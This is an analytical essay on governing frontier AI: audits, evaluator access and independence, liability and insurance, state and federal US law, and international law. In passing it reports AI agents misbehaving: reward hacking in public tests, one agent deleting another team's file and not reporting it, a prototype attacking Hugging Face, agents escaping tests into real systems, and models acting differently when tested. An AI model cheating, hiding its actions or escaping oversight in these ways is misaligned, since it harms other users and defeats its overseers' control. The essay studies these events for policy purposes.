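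Audits also go out of date, sometimes within days. An accurate report on a test network inspected in April could be useless by July if the company had connected new machines. Under the plan, each finding would state the conditions it depends on and would lapse when they changed. Automated monitoring and a fresh review after any serious incident would cover the period between full audits.

Several contributors to the plan work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems, and the plan would bring those organisations business. Their main point is still hard to dispute. Companies have good reasons to keep some safety details secret, so the public can rely on those details only if someone independent has seen them.

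### Access

Until recently, outside evaluators usually saw a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late. A model can cause serious harm while only the company's staff are using it. Much of the risk depends on procedures around the model, such as whether monitoring covers every place where it runs. And a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has been preparing to work inside developers, so the argument suits its own plans. But the attack on Hugging Face, which was led by an unreleased prototype, supports the argument.

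In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic began in October with six people from METR, who can publish their conclusions without the company's approval (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*).

Auditors who are free to publish their conclusions may not be free to publish the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the text, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it was protecting details that could help other developers move faster, which is a commercial reason but also a safety reason if developers are racing. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic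 had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material. Readers know that important evidence is missing, but they can't check METR's interpretation of it, and METR says that much of it had several plausible readings.

Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the evaluator's full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator, while the public gets a summary. At least one reader with legal powers would then see the evaluator's full findings.

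OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo, on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers them credible choices but argues that they have less than the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged on 12 September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, whose signatories agreed to appoint outside auditors, and did not mention Altman's pledge. No law defines what an evaluator must be able to see, so a company can keep its weaker promise without keeping the stronger one.

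Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that access alone won't achieve much if evaluators have too few people or if managers ignore them. Apollo proposes that a developer state its safety claims precisely and that the evaluator publicly try to prove or disprove them. If a company claims that it monitors every agent able to run code, for example, an evaluator could pick a hundred runs at random and check whether each has a monitoring record. OpenAI would probably have failed this check in June 2026, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

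### Who pays the auditor

In most industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose a client and its fees. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for its 2000 audit and $27 million for other work.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits,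 and the factories cut their pollution. The method would transfer only partly to AI, because a chimney's smoke can be measured again, while two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about how a model would behave unobserved.

METR, which evaluates AI models, tries to stay independent by relying on donations, taking no money from AI companies and refusing gifts from employees of frontier developers. But it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies it assesses, and it needs their permission to see private information. A developer that disliked its findings could withdraw both the credit and the access.

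Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its criteria and says that an evaluator should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. Anthropic has also chosen the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. The two companies formed a joint business group in December 2025 to sell services built on Claude. Accenture is far too large to depend on one partner, but a report that damaged confidence in Claude would also damage Accenture's business in those services. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, which might have the opposite bias because it is the main distributor of open-weight models and gains when customers lose faith in closed ones.

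Auditors' staff also bring conflicts of interest. Many of the people best able to examine a frontier developer used to work for one, and may own its shares or hope to return. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period before anyone moves between auditing and working for a developer, in either direction.

Other critics worry about evaluators' beliefs rather than money. Some evaluators have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supported much research on AI risk. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that they have been attacked for these ties. Someone who already expects a catastrophe may read an ambiguous result as alarming, just as a developer may read it as reassuring. Disclosure rules don't prevent this, but several evaluators with different backgrounds could expose one another's assumptions.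 They would still share the field's weak methods. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) finds as many questions about the state of the science as about the evaluators' independence.

### Comparing models in public

An evaluator doesn't need the developer's permission to test products already on sale. Gray Swan, a security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of such products, in December 2026. It covers 17 sets of tests, including tests of how easily users can get past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical and biological weapons. The company keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

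One set of tests measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

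| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). Google's results range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a buyer has to check the particular model, not just its maker.

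The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. A single scenario could therefore account for the gap between Astra and Fable, but not for the gap between either of them and Grok. Such tests matter because small-scale cheating may be a sign of worse behaviour when more is at stake, as the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, suggests. An Anthropic study from August, which InternetUA also cites, supports this, since models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously.

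A buyer can learn little from Astra's low score about OpenAI's unreleased models, including the one behind the attack on Hugging Face, which was reward hacking on a large scale. Public comparison influences developers mainly through their customers. A bank choosing an agent now has a reason to reject one that cheats in half its runs, and a developer that loses such customers has a reason to fix the agent.

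### Ball's bargain

A state could instead offer developers something valuable in return for submitting to inspection. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes legal protection. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later worked on AI policy in Donald Trump's White House, sets out seven steps:

1. A legislature empowers a government commission to license private bodies that write and enforce safety standards. Applicants must show technical and legal competence and independence from the industry.
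2. A developer may choose to join. A private body then certifies that it meets the body's published standards, and audits it once a year.
3. In return, the developer gains a safe harbour: nobody can sue it in tort, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, over other people's misuse of its models.
4. The commission regularly audits each private body and decides whether to renew its licence.
5. The safe harbour does not protect a developer that has been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
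6. A private body can withdraw the protection from a developer that breaks its standards.
7. The commission can revoke the licence of a private body that has been negligent, for example by ignoring a developer's violations.

The protection covers only misuse. If a gang uses a certified model to extort money from hospitals, the hospitals cannot sue the developer unless it was at least grossly negligent. They can sue as before if the developer's own agent escapes from a test and breaks into their systems. Ball gives almost the same example of an escape, so Hugging Face would have kept its claim against OpenAI.

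Ball defends the safe harbour by comparing AI with electricity and the telephone. People do not sue a phone company when a swindler uses its network. Phone and power companies accept heavy regulation in exchange for this protection, and their technologies have so many uses that courts could not sensibly hold them liable for every harmful one. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a power company cannot make electricity that works only for lawful purposes, whereas an AI developer can train a model to refuse some requests and can monitor how customers use it. The proposal also gives victims of misuse no other source of compensation. One of Ball's variations partly answers this objection by limiting the safe harbour to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage. For larger incidents, either the law would presume that the developer had taken reasonable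 care unless victims proved otherwise, or the developer would lose the protection.

A safe harbour in American law also would not stop a court in another country from hearing a victim's claim, though the victim might struggle to collect damages from a company with no assets there.

Ball's scheme derives largely from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They propose that the government license competing private regulators and set the results they must achieve, such as a maximum rate of accidents, but let them decide how. Every company in the market would have to hire one of these regulators. Ball would make joining voluntary and let the private bodies choose their own standards at first, with official targets to follow once there is enough data on actual harms. A voluntary scheme may be easier to enact and lets companies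 compare it with ordinary liability, but a mandatory one covers careless developers, who are the least likely to volunteer. The voluntary scheme's reward is also a weaker incentive for developers that publish open-weight models, since they might be unable to meet any strict standard against misuse and so have nothing to gain by applying.

### Shopping for the easiest certifier

If developers can choose among certifiers, they may choose the most lenient, and certifiers may lower their standards to attract them. Credit rating agencies did something similar before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks could choose which agencies to pay to rate their mortgage investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed.

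Ball's answer is that when the commission revokes a private body's licence, every developer that the body certified loses its safe harbour. If companies A and B both choose a certifier known to be lax and B's model causes a disaster, A becomes open to lawsuits too, so A should prefer a stricter certifier from the start. This recreates some of the shared risk that made American nuclear operators watch one another closely.

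The threat has two weaknesses. It takes effect only after a disaster, and it may be hard to carry out. If one body certified most of the leading developers, revoking its licence would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once, so the commission might hesitate. American prosecutors faced a similar problem in 2005 with the accounting firm KPMG, which admitted to selling illegal tax shelters. Arthur Andersen had collapsed after a criminal conviction three years earlier, leaving only four global accounting firms, so prosecutors settled with KPMG for $456 million instead of risking the loss of another.

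Checking auditors more often would catch leniency sooner. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can fine or bar them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, along with standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A commission could also assign certifiers itself, as the Gujarat researchers did. That would reduce the competition that Ball values, in which private bodies try new methods, such as using AI agents to monitor developers, and specialise in particular kinds of company. But they could still compete for licences, and the commission could give more work to those whose findings held up when checked again.

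### Liability and insurance

Liability gives developers a reason to take care, because they may have to pay for the harm they cause. Ball argues that courts are badly suited to making the rules for frontier AI because most cases end in dismissal or a settlement and other companies learn nothing from them, only about half the money reaches the victims, and lawyers tend to pursue whichever company is richest. These are real faults, but courts can at least respond to accidents that no legislator foresaw. Liability also gives victims a role, which auditing does not, because an auditor answers to the company or the state.

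Insurance replaces the uncertain cost of a future lawsuit with an annual premium. An insurer that must pay for accidents has reason to charge less to developers that isolate their test machines and respond to alarms promptly, and it can refuse to cover those that don't. To set these prices, the insurer has to know what happens inside each company, so it has reason to want honest audits. If it charges every developer the same, insurance can increase the risk, because the insurer now pays for accidents the developer causes.

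#### Losses too large to pay

A company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster that costs $100 billion, and a safety measure would halve that chance. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Who bears the cost | Expected cost per year | Yearly saving from the safety measure |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $1 billion | $500 million |
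| A developer with $2 billion and no insurance | $20 million | $10 million |
| A developer with $10 billion in assets and insurance combined | $100 million | $50 million |

If the measure costs $40 million a year, the uninsured developer loses money by adopting it, while the insured one gains if its premium falls to match the lower risk. If it costs $200 million, neither has a financial reason to adopt it, although society would still be much better off if they did. Compulsory insurance therefore strengthens the incentive, but not enough to match the harm. The richest developers could pay for a larger disaster than these two could, but not for one on the scale of COVID-19. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the cost of that pandemic to the United States alone at about $16 trillion.

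Insurers also fear large losses that strike many customers at once. A flaw in one widely used agent could produce claims from a thousand hospitals in the same week, and AI's history is too short for anyone to price that risk with confidence. In late 2025 several American insurers, including WR Berkley and Great American, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide such requests quickly and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to carry explicit cover for AI risks. If insurers exclude AI, developers will need special policies, and the insurers that offer them will have more influence over safety.

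American nuclear power has one way of covering very large losses. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each operator buys private insurance, now about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner has to contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion, so each owner has a financial interest in the safety of all the others. The act also caps the industry's liability at that total, which critics regard as a subsidy, and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any losses beyond it.

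In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil suggests that courts add punitive damages when a developer causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. The damages would reflect the larger danger, and the developer would pay them before a catastrophe left it unable to. Hugging Face's losses in July 2026 were modest, for example, but a court using Weil's method could have considered what the same agents might have done to a hospital network. Judges would need a defensible estimate of a disaster that never happened, and experts' estimates could easily differ a thousandfold.

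### California and New York

Two American states have passed laws aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier models. California was first with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended in early 2026, closely follows the California law.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
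| Main targets | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties for those above $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers above the same revenue line |
| Publication | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Similar documents |
| Serious incidents | Report to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Report to the state within 72 hours |
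| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Under SB 53, a large developer must follow the framework it publishes and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California's attorney general can therefore enforce commitments that were previously voluntary. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models that only its own staff use. The law protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a serious danger. In New York, a new office within the Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers and publish a yearly report.

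Neither law requires an external audit. SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, would have required one, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 only requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators. Its maximum penalty per violation is only 0.2% of the annual revenue that qualifies a developer as large, so embarrassment and the risk of repeated violations probably matter more than a single fine.

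SB 53's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and deception counts if a model uses it to get around the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so a duty to report it would have depended on whether it involved deception of this kind. Even in a clear case, the developer would have had to report only to California officials, because the law does not require developers to warn victims, in the United States or abroad.

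The law's threshold may also become outdated. Ball points out that developers built the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, largely by training existing models further. These models were plainly at the frontier, but many thresholds based on computing power would have missed them. Ball would instead regulate the company and everything it builds. The two states partly do this, since the revenue test concerns the company, but the computing test still decides which companies and models their laws cover.

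Federal action could override both laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and some senators want Congress to displace them. Florida has gone further than either law with a lawsuit. It has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Such an order would bind one company immediately, without a new statute, but a judge would have to decide which safeguards were good enough.

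### What the Federal Trade Commission can enforce

The Federal Trade Commission can use its power over deceptive business practices to enforce promises about AI safety. It can demand documents and testimony from a company it suspects of deception. If the company had promised safeguards it lacked, the agency could seek an order requiring changes. Such orders often require years of outside assessments to check that the company complies. Facebook and other technology firms have operated under such orders over privacy. The agency could therefore impose something close to an external audit without any new law.

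The FTC's power over deception is strongest where a company has made a specific claim. Every published safety framework therefore gives the FTC something to enforce, but it also gives company lawyers a reason to make the next framework vaguer. A law that prescribes what a framework must contain, as SB 53 partly does, limits how vague it can be.

Since 2006 the FTC has had explicit authority over deceptive or unfair conduct in the United States, even when the victims are abroad. That authority could help a foreign customer who relied on a false safety claim. It is less certain to help a bystander such as Services Australia, which was not OpenAI's customer when an OpenAI agent entered its statistics portal.

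### Congress and licensing

Congress has not passed a law of this kind. In mid-September 2026 Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, sought quick approval for the AI Emergency Button Act, a "kill switch" bill, but a fellow senator blocked it (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). On 29 September, the day of the White House Accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which would require safety reviews. Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 2026).

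Both senators had asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block, so the objections do not show how a full vote would have gone. Warner promised to keep trying. Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters would then have to reintroduce them.

A more ambitious draft from bipartisan talks would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block the release of dangerous models, and ban state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence outright and Senator Josh Hawley had his own safety bill, but senators expected none of the bills to move soon (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce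 an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

A power to block releases comes close to licensing, under which a company needs the state's permission before it acts. Drug makers need approval to sell a medicine, and nuclear operators need a licence to run a reactor. Licensing puts the burden of proof on the company. It also works when the possible harm is more than a company could pay in damages, because the state can refuse permission before anyone is hurt.

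Critics of licensing worry about competence and favouritism. A government agency may lack people who understand the newest models, and a slow or expensive procedure favours large companies that can withstand the delay and cost. Officials could also use the power to reward friends or punish a developer that had refused a military contract. Ball wants the government to license private certifiers and make certification voluntary for developers, partly so that no single agency makes such decisions.

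The stage at which a licence applies matters as much as who grants it. Requiring a licence to train a model, rather than only to release it, would cover research prototypes, but the regulator would have to judge a model that did not yet exist. It could instead assess the company's test network, monitoring and ability to stop a run, which it can inspect before training starts. Such a licence would bind every developer in the country's jurisdiction, including those that make no voluntary commitments, but a rival in another country would need permission only from its own government.

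## What international law already requires of states and companies

A licence from one government does not bind a developer in another country, but some rules of international law bind every government. States make international law mainly by signing treaties and by following practices they accept as legally required, known as customary law. Few of the rules mention AI, but most are broad enough to apply to it. For example, according to Just Security, an online law journal, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, applies the law on the use of force to all weapons, whatever their technology.

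### Why the law reaches companies through states

States wrote most international law for one another, so it normally does not bind companies. A few rules do bind non-state actors. An armed group fighting a civil war must obey the basic laws of war, and the International Criminal Court can try individuals, including company executives, for war crimes, though it cannot try companies.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) finds that human rights law places no legal duty on private companies to guard against AI as a threat to human existence. Under the UN's 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should avoid causing or contributing to abuses and deal with any that occur, but the principles are not legally binding. States do have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, and they carry it out through national law. For instance, a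 2017 French law requires the country's largest companies to publish and follow plans for preventing serious abuses in their operations and supply chains.

A government harmed by a foreign AI company can make a claim against the company's home state by arguing either that the company's conduct counts as the state's own or that the state failed to control the company.

### When private conduct counts as a state's own

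The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the tests for attributing conduct to a state in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). International courts regularly rely on its articles, although they are not a treaty. The examples below come from the Commission's official commentary (2007).

| Basis | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State organ | The body is part of the state, at any level | A ministry, a mayor or a police officer |
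| Delegated authority | The law gives a private body public powers, and it is using them at the time | A security firm that guards prisoners |
| Instructions, direction or control | The state ordered the conduct, or directed or controlled the specific operation | "Volunteers" whom a state sends to a neighbouring country |
| Later adoption | The state acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own | Iran's decision in 1979 to prolong the occupation of the US embassy |

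#### A contractor

A government contract alone does not make a company's conduct attributable to the state. A firm that sells software to a ministry for summarising tax law is acting for itself. But if the law empowers the same firm to run an agent that decides who may enter the country, the state is responsible for those decisions, even when the firm exceeds its powers.

Suppose instead that an intelligence service hires a firm to collect public information abroad, and the firm's AI agent breaks into a private database. According to the International Law Commission, a state that gives lawful instructions does not generally take on the risk that private parties will carry them out unlawfully. The state would still be responsible if the break-in was really incidental to the mission, or if the service had effective control of the operation. Disputes over responsibility could become common,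 because AI agents often take steps that nobody ordered.

#### A state-backed hacking group

A hacking unit inside an intelligence service is a state organ. State responsibility is harder to establish for groups that a government pays, equips or shelters. In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered the contras, rebels whom the United States had funded and supported against Nicaragua's government. It held the United States responsible for its own support but not for everything the contras did, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they committed abuses.

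In 1999, the UN's war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test: whether a state had "overall control" of an armed group, which meant helping to plan and supervise its military operations as well as paying for them. In 2007, the ICJ declined to adopt that test for state responsibility. A victim of hacking therefore has to connect the government to the particular operation. An AI agent may make this harder, since it can choose a target itself and leave no order that names the victim. The FBI's finding that North Korea was behind the October 2026 theft from Binance would settle the legal question if the thieves were officials, but not if the government had merely sheltered them.

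#### An independent AI company

None of the four tests normally covers a developer that trains its own models and sells them to the public. Neither regulation nor a voluntary agreement such as the White House Accord makes the developer part of the state. Even state ownership is not enough. The International Law Commission cites a case in which a state-owned oil company seized property, but there was no proof that the state had used its ownership to direct the seizure.

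A developer's operation could be attributed to a state if its government ordered that particular operation or adopted it afterwards. Praise alone would not count as adoption, because the state must clearly accept the conduct as its own.

### The duty to prevent harm to other countries

A state may be responsible for failing to prevent harm caused by a company even if it is not responsible for the company's conduct. Its duty of due diligence requires it to take reasonable steps to stop activity under its control from seriously harming other states. Discussions of this duty usually start with two old cases, neither about technology.

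Under international law, a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. The International Court of Justice applied this rule to Albania in 1949, after two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel in October 1946 and more than 40 sailors died. The court never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because the minelaying could not have happened without Albania's knowledge and Albania had not warned the ships. It accepted indirect evidence, since a victim can rarely collect proof inside another country. A government would have the same difficulty if an unknown AI agent attacked its systems.

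In the Trail Smelter case, fumes from a private company's metal works in British Columbia damaged crops and forests across the border in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state may allow its territory to be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence proves the injury. The tribunal also ordered controls on the smelter, so Canada had to change how a private business operated as well as pay for past damage. Canada had already agreed by treaty to pay for the damage, which weakens the case as a precedent.

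#### Reasonable steps for AI

Due diligence is a duty to make an effort, so harm alone does not prove a breach. According to a Columbia Law School blog, the customary rule against significant environmental harm requires states to act in a particular manner, not to guarantee a result. The ICJ restated the standard in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. According to an analysis from the University of Auckland, states must "employ all means reasonably available to them" to prevent harm, and the standard for climate change is "stringent". States must also consider activities that look insignificant alone but add up to a serious risk. *Interlinkages between human rights, climate action and due diligence obligations of states* (Subedi, 2025) argues that the opinion turned a fairly soft principle into a powerful standard. But advisory opinions do not bind states, and this one does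 not determine how strict the standard should be for AI.

What is reasonable depends on how much a government knows, what it can do and how severe the harm could be. A country that hosts a frontier developer might have to require isolated test machines, live monitoring and prompt reports of escapes, and pass warnings on to the countries affected. If a country hosts only a rented server, it might only need to have the server disconnected once someone reports an attack.

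The main dispute is likely to be over what a state knew or could have foreseen. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a post on Just Security from the non-profit Partnership on AI, warns that states usually answer for foreseeable harms, while an agent's actions may be unpredictable. Unpredictability would have been a good defence at the start of 2026, but it is weaker now that several developers have admitted that their agents broke into real systems during tests. Governments can foresee that agents may break into other systems, even if nobody can predict which ones.

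#### The dispute over cyber operations

Governments disagree about whether due diligence binds them when harm travels through computer networks. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Americans, Chinese and Russians, agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan treat due diligence online as a legal duty, but the United States and the United Kingdom said in 2021 that they had not seen enough state practice to establish one.

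Supporters of a duty argue that the Corfu Channel rule is general, so it need not be proved again for each technology. Sceptics reply that customary law comes from what states do, and some fear that a duty would require states to monitor all traffic on their networks. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of cyber law by an international group of experts, partly addresses this fear. It accepts a binding duty to stop harmful operations that a state knows about, but no general duty to monitor or prevent them.

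The supporters have the better legal argument, since the ICJ did not limit its rule to mines or the sea. But the narrow version of the duty would do little about accidents in testing, because they may be over before any official hears of them. The United States, which matters most because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based there, does not accept the duty.

Lawyers have tried to narrow the disagreement. The Oxford Process, a group that includes former US State Department legal adviser Harold Koh, began during the COVID-19 pandemic while talks elsewhere were deadlocked. Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI* reports that the group has produced several statements on how international law applies to cyber operations, each with more than 100 signatories, and plans to address AI. These statements are not law, but governments may draw on them when they set out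 their own positions.

### Whether states must already regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues make a more ambitious argument. They claim that existing law already obliges every state to regulate AI because of the danger of human extinction. Their case has six steps:

1. AI might cause human extinction. Nobody knows how likely this is, but the probability is not zero.
2. Where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. This is the precautionary principle, as the Rio Declaration on the environment put it in 1992.
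3. The principle is now part of general international law and applies beyond the environment.
4. It requires states to act and does not merely permit them to.
5. The right to life obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies and threats that cross borders.
6. Together with the precautionary principle, this duty covers grave but uncertain threats, so states must regulate AI.

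The fifth step has the firmest support. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, holds that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life. In a complaint against Australia, it considered dangers from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. The European Court of Human Rights has required states to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, a list that would be a fair outline for a law on frontier AI. The Committee also holds that a state can violate the right to life before anyone dies. That would be a great advantage in governing AI, because under the International Law Commission's articles a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event happens, which is too late to be of any use if the event is human extinction.

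The third and fourth steps are the most doubtful, and Druzin and colleagues cite much of the contrary evidence themselves. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. Of the legal scholars they cite, Arie Trouwborst limits the principle to the environment, and James Crawford describes a weaker version that justifies regulation without requiring it. The best authority for a binding duty of precaution is a 2011 opinion from a chamber of the UN's law of the sea tribunal, which said that states sponsoring private seabed miners must act on plausible signs of danger, even when the science is incomplete. But the opinion concerned environmental damage under a detailed treaty on mining.

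The sixth step also goes further than its sources. The Human Rights Committee endorsed precaution when discussing climate change and environmental damage. In police protection cases, the European Court has required a "real and immediate risk" to particular people, and a disputed forecast about future AI would not meet that test.

Another critic, the American law professor John McGinnis, argues that AI's benefits are certain and its existential risk speculative, so regulation should wait until officials know more. Druzin and colleagues respond that even Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, accepts it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This is a good answer to the claim that governments should do nothing, but it does not help them choose between a reporting rule and a ban on training larger models, since both could count as precautions.

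The two leading AI powers could dispute the duty. China has signed the treaty on civil and political rights but not ratified it. The United States has ratified it but denies that the treaty protects people abroad, and does not accept individual complaints to the Human Rights Committee. Druzin and colleagues reply that the right to life is also customary law, which binds both countries, but a foreign victim relying on customary law would have no committee to complain to.

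Even if the whole argument succeeded, states would keep wide discretion over how to comply, and Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to later work. The United States might point to California's modest law and claim to have done enough. It would be easier to defend the narrower argument that governments have a duty to guard against the kinds of accident that have already happened, because that doesn't require agreement about extinction. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, September 2026) takes the technology leaders' own warnings as a reason for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Those warnings are also useful evidence for a due diligence claim, since a government can hardly call a danger unforeseeable after its own leading companies have warned of it.

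### Resolution 1540 as a model

The Security Council can create duties for all UN members without waiting for them to sign a treaty. It used this power in Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan admitted that February to passing nuclear technology to other countries. The resolution requires every state to prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also secure related materials and control their borders and exports.

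These duties already cover some uses of AI. A state must prohibit a private group from making a biological weapon, whether the group learned the method from a textbook or an AI model. It is less clear whether the duties cover the model itself. "Related materials" include technology that appears in the relevant treaties or on national control lists, so a state could add the parameters of a dangerous model to its list. In January 2025 the United States announced export controls on the parameters of the most advanced closed models, for wider security reasons, but it abandoned them in May.

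By 2022 nearly all UN members had reported at least once to the committee that oversees the resolution, and many had passed new laws. But the committee depends heavily on what governments tell it and cannot punish them. Laws also achieve little where a government lacks customs officers to enforce them or has lost control of its territory. Islamic State made and used mustard gas in Iraq and Syria more than a decade after the resolution passed.

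A Security Council resolution on AI modelled on Resolution 1540 could require every state to outlaw the theft of model parameters, for example, and to name an office that receives warnings from abroad. Common minimum laws would also reduce what Kyle Chan, in the Brookings collection, calls "safety arbitrage", in which malicious groups look for the least restricted AI systems. But Resolution 1540 could simply forbid private groups to have nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, whereas private companies lawfully build most advanced AI. The Council would have to define which conduct is unacceptable, without anything like the lists of dangerous items that weapons treaties and export control groups had compiled over the decades before Resolution 1540.

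The politics would be at least as difficult. Some governments complained in 2004 that the 15 members of the Security Council were making law for everyone else. They would have more reason to complain about AI, because the United States and China are home to most leading developers and can veto any resolution that burdens those companies. The resolution most likely to pass would be strict with criminals and terrorists but lenient with developers, so it would largely fail to address accidents during testing.

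### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The first binding international treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. The treaty aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its obligations apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each state must also address the risks from other private actors, either by applying the treaty's obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures".

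The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records three different approaches to private actors. Norway will apply the convention's obligations to them. The EU will do so through its AI Act, for companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU. Ukraine has chosen other measures. This flexibility made it easier for countries with very different laws to sign, but the same company could face strict duties in one member country and few in another.

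States do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still respect international law. National defence is outside the treaty altogether. A government could therefore exempt much of a developer's work for intelligence agencies and the armed forces, however dangerous it was. Research on systems not yet in use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty might therefore apply if an agent escaped from a test and reached people's health data.

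Druzin and colleagues criticise the treaty for not addressing extinction. It does require members to consider banning or suspending uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights, but each member decides for itself which uses those are.

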